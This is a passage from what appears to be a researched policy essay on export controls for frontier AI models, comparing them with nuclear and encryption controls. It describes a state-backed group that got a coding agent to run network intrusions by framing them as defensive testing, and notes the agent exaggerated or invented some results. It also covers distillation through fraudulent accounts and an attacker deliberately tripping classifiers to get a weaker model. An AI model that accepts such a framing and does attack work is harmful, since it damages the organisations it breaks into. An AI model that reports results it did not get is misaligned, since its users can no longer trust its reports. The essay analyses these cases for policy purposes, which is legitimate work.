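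Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, called the result novel for several reasons. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

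Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, but more so for some things than for others. A model's weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled "technology" if they contain information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Access itself is the hardest to bring under the law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

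The government might argue that giving someone access to a model releases the technology, because a user can copy the model's abilities through distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this would probably fail. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts that version. By analogy, the essay argues, the possibility of laboriously copying a model should not make every conversation with it an export.

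The court never ruled on Legion's claims because the company dropped its suit after the order ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A future administration could therefore issue a similar order, and neither suppliers nor their foreign customers can be sure whether a court would uphold it.

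### British testers shut out and let back in

Britain's AI Security Institute normally tests leading American models before their release. Its director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been given access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

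Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at Washington's request or by its own choice.

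Washington reversed the policy in October, and on the 12th Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep pre-release access to the most powerful models. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

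Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and tests these models partly to find weaknesses their developers would want to fix. It was easy to exclude because the companies knew who was asking and its institute had no reason to disguise itself. Access controls work best against users who identify themselves honestly, and most of those users are the ones a supplier has least reason to fear.

### Espionage through a commercial account

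In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, which it disclosed that November. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group built software that passed tasks to the agent and persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security testing.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The model surveyed networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data, while people intervened at only a few points. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them.

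The figure for the model's share of the work is Anthropic's own estimate, and it does not measure how much the model added to what the group could have done without it. Independent analysts stressed that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open-source, and that the campaign was new mainly in its volume and in how the group coordinated the work. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check them.

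The campaign is still strong evidence that a state can use permitted access for attacks. The group used a commercial product, so it didn't need to steal weights. Woodward and Rogoyski note that such campaigns have so far relied on basic security failings, so the group also didn't need the rare ability to build a browser exploit. A supplier that withheld its model's most dangerous cyber skills could therefore still have supplied most of what the group wanted.

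Controlled access gave Anthropic a chance to notice the group's activity, which a supplier of weights would not have had, because the group's instructions and the names of its targets passed through the company's computers. An intelligence service that wants to keep its operations secret now has a good reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines, even if that model is a few months behind. Monitoring may therefore push the most careful states away from hosted models and catch mainly the careless ones, though making a rival use a weaker tool is still useful.

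### What a copy can learn from permitted answers

Distillation is a more basic problem for anyone who wants to export access alone. Suppose a foreign developer asks a hosted model to solve a million ordinary programming problems. None of the requests concerns hacking, so the supplier has no reason to block them. The developer then trains its own model on the answers. That model gets better at programming, and the supplier's filters and account checks don't apply to it.

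How good the copy will be at hacking depends on how closely dangerous skills are tied to general ability. If the middle version of the bundling argument is right, the copy's better programming will also make it better at hacking, so the supplier will have helped build a hacking tool without ever answering a question about hacking. If exploits need separate practice, the copy will be worse at them than the original, at least until its developer provides that practice.

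American accusations of distillation grew more specific during 2026. In an April memorandum, the White House called distillation a national security concern. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Also in June, OpenAI suspended developers affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions.

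Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 1,160 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that many over a few months, so a supplier that looked at each account separately might see nothing odd. It would have to notice that thousands of accounts were acting together, for example from similar payment methods or questions.

These figures measure how much Claude answered, not how much Alibaba's models learned. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, which is a guess, the exchanges would have produced 29 billion tokens. That is about 5% of the text on which EleutherAI trained its small models in *Deep Ignorance*, and far too little to train a leading model from scratch. It could still be a lot for the later stages of training, where developers use fewer but better examples. Its value would depend on the questions sent from the accounts and how many of the answers Alibaba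 used.

The case against Moonshot is harder to assess. The president's science adviser accused the company of distilling Fable for Kimi K3, but Moonshot would have had little time to do so. Fable 5 was available for about three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That would have given the company less than three weeks of access, interrupted by an 18-day gap. It could have used Fable's answers in the final stages of training, or distilled older Claude models over a much longer period. But Fable alone is unlikely to explain most of what K3 can do.

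To measure how much capability a model gains from a hosted model's answers, researchers could train two copies of one model, one on answers from the hosted model and the other on an equal number of answers from elsewhere. They would then compare both copies with the hosted model on useful and dangerous tasks. The accusations against Alibaba and Moonshot include no such comparison. A Chinese model's resemblance to an American one is weak evidence of a transfer, because their developers may have used similar training text and methods.

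Even if distillation explains why K3 was weak at exploits, that would give a supplier little reassurance. If a rival can copy general ability and then train its model on exploits itself, blocking the dangerous answers mainly delays the rival.

### Subsidiaries, resellers and stolen weights

Some Chinese companies have obtained American AI services without using fake accounts. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in Singapore. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's armed forces, but American export law did not bar the sales.

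The developers also set different limits on access, so a buyer refused by one can try another. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong, and has reportedly acted against distillation carried out through subsidiaries in Singapore.

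The Atlantic Council compares this with the trade in spyware, which dozens of countries agreed to control in 2013. Some states never joined the agreement and others barely enforced it. When Israel restricted QuaDream's spyware exports, the company set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers. The Council therefore wants suppliers and resellers to find out who ultimately owns each business customer, and governments to track the people behind restricted companies as well as the company names.

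Tracing accounts to a common owner would probably do more against distillation than closing them one at a time, because it could end the whole operation. If Anthropic had closed 90% of the 25,000 accounts before anyone used them, the other 2,500 could still have conducted 2.9 million exchanges at the same average rate. Tracing would do much less against espionage, because a group that wants to break into 30 organisations needs only a few accounts and can put more effort into making each one convincing.

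The June shutdown cut off every user of both models within hours, including any foreign intelligence officer who had an account. No control on exported weights could have done that. An attack that needed a model's help at every step would have stopped, but a developer that had already collected millions of answers could have kept training on them.

Limits on access work only if the weights stay with the supplier. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A state that stole Fable 5's weights would also get its hacking ability. A supplier that expects its weights to be stolen eventually therefore has some reason to remove dangerous skills even from a model it never intends to export.

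## Nuclear energy and encryption as earlier attempts to export only the civil use

Governments have tried at least twice to export the civil use of a technology while keeping its dangerous use to themselves. They sold nuclear reactors to states they did not want to have bombs. The United States also let companies sell encryption abroad, provided it was weak enough for American intelligence agencies to break. Both sides of the AI debate cite these cases. Nuclear energy seems to show that the two uses can be separated, because dozens of countries have reactors and only nine have nuclear weapons. Export-grade encryption is a standard example of how trying to separate them can go wrong.

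### Fuel that was not supposed to explode

Reactors and bombs both use uranium or plutonium. Each element has several isotopes, whose atoms differ in weight, and some isotopes sustain a chain reaction much better than others. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share, and reactors turn some of the remaining uranium into plutonium.

In March 1946 the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that an international agency run all dangerous nuclear work and leave the rest to states and companies. The board of consultants that wrote it, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or making the weapon. By that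 test uranium mining was dangerous, while using radioactive tracers in medicine was safe.

Power reactors were harder to classify, and for these the board relied partly on denaturing, in which the supplier would mix the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. This would make the material unsuitable for bombs but still usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate two isotopes of one element, so the recipient would need a large and difficult plant to separate them. The board estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

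Denaturing resembles capability removal because both change the product itself instead of relying on the owner's good intentions. The board warned, however, that new methods might make denatured material explosive, and that the line between safe and dangerous work would "not stay fixed".

Public discussion was less careful, and in April the State Department (1946) published a clarification by 12 scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. Building a separation plant and processing enough material would probably take one to three years, but a state that already had a plant would need only months. Similarly, a state can restore a skill removed from an AI model faster if it already has the data and the experts.

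Denaturing proved weakest for plutonium. Plutonium-240, the isotope meant to spoil the material for weapons, gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted. But according to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), even a simple bomb that detonated at the worst possible moment would yield one or a few kilotons. The destruction radius of a one-kiloton bomb would be about a third of that of the Hiroshima bomb. An advanced nuclear state could get roughly normal yields from the same material. Only nearly pure plutonium-238 is unusable in a bomb, because it produces too much heat.

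The United States tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 and disclosed the test in 1977. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...* (Jones, 2013) notes that the test succeeded, with a yield below 20 kilotons, but that its details remain controversial. The Department of Energy reports that every state with plutonium weapons nevertheless chose to make purer plutonium for them. Denaturing therefore made plutonium less convenient for weapons but not safe to export.

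Denaturing worked much better for uranium. Denatured uranium has a low share of uranium-235, and a state that wants to raise that share needs an enrichment plant.

### Atoms for Peace and India's reactor

The international agency that the board wanted never took over dangerous nuclear work, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a looser arrangement to the United Nations, Atoms for Peace, under which countries with nuclear technology would help others use it for civil purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. It promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, but states own the reactors.

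Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so it produced plutonium, and India built its own plant nearby to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise.

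Supporters of the bundling argument can fairly cite this case, because the same reactor was used for research and for a weapon. But the 1946 board had judged reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it, too dangerous for any single state to run. Canada and the United States had exported something in that category and accepted a promise of peaceful use instead of a physical barrier. India's test is therefore stronger evidence against relying on promises than against the possibility of separating civil from military uses.

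Know-how was harder than equipment to restrict to civil use. Oppenheimer and his colleagues accepted in 1946 that passing on any part of America's nuclear knowledge could speed up a rival's weapons effort. Indian scientists trained in Western laboratories before they built their extraction plant.

After the test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, according to research cited in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained a right to civil nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager report some evidence that states receiving civil nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, but that states joining the treaty are less likely to. Not all of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done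 so, although American protection of allies explains part of that restraint.

### What an inspector can measure

Inspectors can distinguish civil from military uses of nuclear energy because they can measure how much uranium a state has and how highly it is enriched. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to 3.5–5%, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90% or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Uranium enriched above 20% officially counts as highly enriched.

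Quantity matters because a weapon needs a minimum amount of material, which rises steeply as enrichment falls. American officials once used a rough formula for a one-kiloton weapon:

kilograms of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

where C is the share of uranium-235. Pure uranium-235 gives 2 kg and 20% uranium gives 31 kg. The formula is not much use at low enrichment, and the officials treated uranium enriched to 10% or less as unsuitable for weapons in any quantity.

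The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. The thresholds are 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it assumes a different adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford, so its threshold reflects its budget as well as physics.

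The 20% line is also disputed. Many designs for small reactors need uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%, and Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that uranium becomes usable in weapons somewhere below 20%. They wanted a civil limit of 10 or 12%. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, were unconvinced and thought advocates of a lower limit had almost ignored the harm it would do to civil nuclear technology. In January 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was planning to commission an independent study of the risk, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

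Reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade uranium than their enrichment percentages suggest. By the standard measure of enrichment work, a state that has raised natural uranium to 4% has done about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. At 20% it has done about nine tenths. (The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.) The restoration ratio introduced earlier, which compares the effort of restoring a dangerous ability with the effort of acquiring it from nothing, is therefore about 25% for ordinary reactor fuel and 8% for 20% uranium. In the AI experiments on filtered training data, every measured ratio was below 1%. The comparison is loose because the kinds of work differ, but a state supplied with reactor fuel still has a far larger share of the work left to do than remained in any of those experiments.

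### Whether AI has a weapons grade

The claim that AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade material is partly right. Uranium's enrichment level is an imperfect marker, but it can be useful to inspectors because an instrument can measure it, different inspectors get much the same result, and the owner needs a large plant to change it. A useful marker for AI would need similar properties.

A limit on the computing power used to train a model is one candidate for an AI equivalent of the limit on uranium enrichment. A developer could report the amount used, and an inspector could check some of the records. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so officials would have to lower the limit every few months. A model distilled from a stronger one may also be more dangerous than the computing power used in its own training would suggest.

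Scores on dangerous tasks are closer to what governments care about. A government could, for example, class a model as too dangerous to export if it achieves arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 was below this clear threshold in July 2026, while the best closed models were well above it. But a score depends on the tester's tools and patience, and fine-tuning can raise it cheaply. Unlike the enrichment level of stored uranium, it can also rise when someone finds a better way to prompt the model.

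Chips are AI's closest physical equivalent to uranium, although they resemble raw uranium more than weapons-grade uranium. In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* judged international control feasible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and said the problem would have been "vastly more difficult" if clay or iron would have done. Leading AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can count. But most uses of those chips are harmless, and anyone with a trained model's weights can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

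An inspector could therefore measure some properties of an AI system, but nobody has found one that is closely tied to danger, stable over time and hard for the recipient to change. Such a property may still exist for some capabilities. If developers could show that restoring some removed biological knowledge required years of laboratory data that the recipient did not have, the lack of that data would be a barrier similar to the lack of an enrichment plant.

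### Weak keys for foreign customers

Export controls on encryption failed even though they used a marker that could be measured exactly, the length of the key. An encryption key is a number that locks and unlocks a message. Someone without the key can try every possible number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many, or about 3 followed by 26 zeros.

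In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a 128-bit edition at home and a 40-bit edition abroad. The public keys with which a browser and a website agreed on a secret could be no longer than 512 bits in the export edition. (These keys are longer because attackers have faster ways to break them than trying every possibility.)

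People outside intelligence agencies could also break the weak encryption that American companies were allowed to export. In August 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit encryption of a Netscape session in eight days, mostly with ordinary workstations. American companies complained that foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to export most encryption products with keys of any length after a review, except to a few embargoed states.

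The weak versions remained available after the policy ended because web servers kept supporting old customers. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, in which someone between the browser and the website tampers with that negotiation.

FREAK works as follows:

1. The browser asks for normal encryption, and the attacker changes the request to one for the export version.
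2. A website that still supports the export version replies with a 512-bit public key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or change the traffic.

Breaking one such key took about seven hours and cost about $100 in rented computing power. Many servers kept the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker who broke it once could keep using it. The public website of the National Security Agency, which had wanted weak encryption abroad, was among the sites at risk.

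Logjam exploits a flaw in the negotiation itself and targets a different method of agreeing on a secret. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% relied on the same 512-bit number, and after a week of calculation on it, Logjam's discoverers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

An American visiting an American website in 2015 could therefore lose protection because of a restriction meant for foreigners, which the US government had dropped 15 years earlier.

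### What weak encryption suggests about weakened models

Selling less advanced models abroad, as Chicago Policy Review has proposed, carries some of the same risks. A weakened product may spread back to the country that weakened it. If a foreign company writes software with an export model that has learned little about security, the software may contain more flaws, and American customers may buy it. Chinese developers already offer weakened models, so someone could test whether those models write less secure code.

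When a supplier switches users between a strong and a weak model, attackers can also try to trigger the switch. In Anthropic's apps, Fable 5 requests that classifiers flag as suspicious go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In principle, an attacker could add text to a program to trigger the classifiers, so that a defender who scans the program with Fable 5 gets the weaker model's answer. Unlike FREAK's victims, Fable 5's users see a notice when this happens.

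However, the comparison fails on the point most important to separating useful capabilities from dangerous ones. The US government wanted to withhold what foreigners were buying, because encryption that an intelligence agency cannot break also keeps out well-equipped criminals. By contrast, a bank that uses an AI model to process loans loses no protection if the model knows nothing about pathogens. The lesson of encryption therefore applies well to selling weak cyber defence but poorly to removing biological weapons knowledge.

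Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption on ordinary computers, using published mathematics. Few countries can train a leading AI model, so a supplier can withhold one more effectively than the United States could withhold encryption. Improvements in open-weight models are reducing that power but have not eliminated it.

### Sharing only safety technology

Perhaps a state could avoid the problem by sharing only what makes a dangerous technology safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), this was possible because both countries wanted to prevent accidental escalation and the early devices were simple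 enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

A lock also does little for a state that has no bomb, and it does not make a bomb more powerful. Much AI safety research, by contrast, can also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, improved performance as well as safety. A rival that learned to make its models follow instructions more reliably could use the same method on models that plan attacks.

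Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperating on four areas of research would advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. They judged the first two areas in the table easier to cooperate on than the other two.

| Area | What favours sharing | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about a model or data centre | Confirms claims instead of adding abilities | Inspectors may learn secrets, or a rival may hide a backdoor in the tool |
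| Protocols: agreed safety practices and reporting rules | Mostly records what all sides already know | States may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Basic testing software reveals little | Rivals may use it to build stronger models |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Tests for false or biased answers reveal little | Ways of drawing out dangerous abilities may also improve a model |

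To agree that an exported AI model lacked a dangerous skill, the supplier and recipient would need a demanding test for that skill. But the test would also let the recipient's developers measure how close they were to restoring it. A trusted third party could run the test and report only whether the model passed, although both governments would have to accept its judgement.

If the bundling argument is right, this kind of sharing is still possible but more limited. Research that makes models more capable would be risky to share, but a method of checking how many chips a data centre contains does not make any model better at hacking. An agreed form for reporting AI accidents is safer still. Such cooperation may be worthwhile, but it would not help a state improve its hospitals.

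### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager, examines whether the NPT's bargain could work for AI. It models a race between a leading state and a laggard. Each state accumulates AI knowledge, and every discovery has some chance of being a breakthrough that wins the race for the state that made it. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

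Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both resume racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first.

When the breakthrough matters a lot and ordinary AI brings moderate benefits, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race and would rather stop sharing. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the gap must be exactly two discoveries. At one, the laggard would race, and at three or more, the leader would stop sharing. If the laggard loses 1 unit per period instead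 of 4 when its rival makes the breakthrough, and the leader's loss is reduced in the same way, no gap works.

Paying the laggard without sharing technology can fail where sharing would succeed, because the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader can then stop paying. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

The NPT assumes that states can share reactors without sharing bombs. The model differs slightly, because all its knowledge lies on one path towards the breakthrough and the leader withholds only the latest steps. But it also assumes that the knowledge the leader shares causes no accidents or misuse. If the bundling argument is right, that assumption is false, because each shared discovery may improve the laggard's cyberattacks or weapons research.

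The example can be extended to include this effect. One piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 units per period to a state that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state when both have it, so a leader that breaks the deal by keeping one discovery to itself gains 0.45 per period. If sharing that discovery would also let the laggard do d units of harm per period, the gain from breaking the deal rises to 0.45 + d. The example had only one workable gap to begin with, and a large enough d would leave none. However, the laggard would then resume its own research and might soon make the same discovery. The bundling argument therefore weakens the deal most when the laggard could not make the discovery alone.

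*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a broader bargain led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits (especially with poorer countries), and keep dangerous systems from non-member states. Control over advanced chips would make membership valuable, much as control over highly enriched uranium supports nuclear agreements. O'Keefe acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because chips have many more harmless uses.

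O'Keefe's plan leaves models without seriously dangerous capabilities to each country's own rules. If the bundling argument is right, few of the models that members most want would fall into that group. Sharing benefits would also become harder. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received, and under the bundling argument it would keep the dangerous capabilities too. Members could still offer hosted access or cash, both on his list of possible benefits, because they can stop providing either.

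Control over chips would remain more effective, since it does not require separating useful capabilities from dangerous ones. It would limit how much AI a state outside the agreement could build or run, including AI for its hospitals. If developers could reliably remove dangerous skills, members could offer such states a safe model and keep the chip limits for states trying to build something more dangerous.

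## What an export control can take as its object

An export control has to specify what needs a licence. For AI, governments have tried controlling computing power, model weights, particular abilities and foreigners' access to a model, and some lawyers would add the model's individual answers. Each choice makes most sense under a particular view of whether useful and dangerous capabilities can be separated, even if the officials who made it never discussed that question.

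### Chips and computing power

The US rule of November 2026 measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that their chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed states. In H100s, that is

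12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

or roughly 750 chips. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, and officials add together centres that are digitally linked. Renting through a middleman does not avoid the rule, which also covers a customer from a third country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Older guidance, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. The new rule extends the idea to companies that never own the chips.

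This limits how much AI a company can run but does not limit any particular capability. At 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 750 H100s would need more than five years to do 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold for a leading model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A model with 2 trillion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 1 terabyte and would fit on 16 H100s with some memory left over. A customer with 750 chips could therefore run about 45 copies, which is plenty for a hacking unit, though few for a national economy.

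A government can adopt such a rule without knowing whether anyone can separate dangerous skills from useful ones, because the licence doesn't depend on what the model can do. The only exception based on use is for computing power used solely for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or content to show a customer. That computing power is exempt if someone reports it, but the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software. With this exemption, the US government separates narrow AI from general-purpose AI, and hardly anyone thinks that separation is impossible.

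The rule relies heavily on paperwork. Exporters have to obtain the results of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the centre refuses, officials will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The separate licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand does not apply if the recipient has an American parent company and the exporter files monthly reports.

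A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unlinked centres, or hide behind owners that the checks fail to trace. US officials can also approve direct chip sales to China. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers licence applications case by case for chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that are below 21,000 TPP and below a limit on memory speed. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so officials could approve shipments of chips much like those whose remote use they restrict.

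### Weights above a threshold

In January 2025 the US government tried to control weights as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) required licences for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) during training. Open-weight models were exempt. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, then rescinded it in November 2026.

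The bundling argument suits this kind of control well. If nobody can separate a model's abilities, officials have no reason to examine them one by one, and they can decide on the whole file. Training compute is also fairly easy to administer because developers know how much they used. For language models, a standard estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

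Many large models, however, use only a small part of their network for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by October 2026, a fifth of the threshold. GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits, had been released by then. American law would not have applied to a Chinese developer's model, but an American company that trained a closed model just as efficiently could have exported its weights without triggering the rule.

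A compute threshold also gives developers no reason to make their exports safer. A company that spent millions removing knowledge of pathogens from a model would need the same licence as one that removed nothing, because both models took about as much computation to train. The exemption for open weights makes some sense, since a licence cannot restrain a recipient who can download the file. But it would also have let a company that was refused permission to send its weights to a foreign ministry publish them for anyone to download.

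### China's list of capabilities

China's commerce and science ministries took a more ambitious approach on 16 October 2026, when they proposed adding AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the catalogue into English. The draft would add 23 AI technologies, banning the export of six and requiring licences for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the changes.

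The draft's cybersecurity rules are the closest these controls come to a legal line between useful and dangerous capabilities. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists among the banned technologies AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would only need a licence. The draft separates finding a flaw from using it in an attack, which is roughly where Anthropic's test results show the largest gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

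The line is harder to apply to a model that does both. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the ban depends partly on a model's success rates at tasks such as running malicious code, evading defences and escaping from a closed test environment. An exporter could lower these rates by testing the model less thoroughly, and a recipient could raise them by fine-tuning it. Colville also says the licensed category covers systems that can exploit flaws as well as detect them, which would put some attack capability on the permitted side of the line.

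It is also unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that the category may depend on whether a system is specifically or mainly designed for sensitive uses. A hacking tool for power grids would clearly qualify, but a model that helps millions of people write software might not, even if it could attack a power grid when asked.

For large models in general, the draft uses cruder measures. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or has "world-leading" capability. The parameter threshold covers mixture-of-experts models that fall below the training threshold. ChinaTalk counts four recent Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, but none from Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. A developer could stay just below the parameter threshold, though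 larger models may soon be common. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

"World-leading" means ranking in the global top ten in evaluations by major testing organisations or industry platforms. These evaluations can rank models by overall performance, specialised ability, number of uses, training efficiency or safety, so a model could come under control for being unusually safe. That would make no sense if the only aim were to withhold dangerous skills, but ChinaTalk reads this part of the draft mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. The licence would also cover know-how, such as source code and methods for training a model or running it faster.

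Some entries restrict models according to the data they were trained on. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category, and restrict exports of those trained on less sensitive "important data". Models in the second group would be exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of their training data and they met other conditions, such as not reproducing the important data. A developer could comply by filtering its data, and an official could check the records without establishing everything the model can do. These entries protect China's secrets, but they would not stop the export of a model that learned to write exploits from other data.

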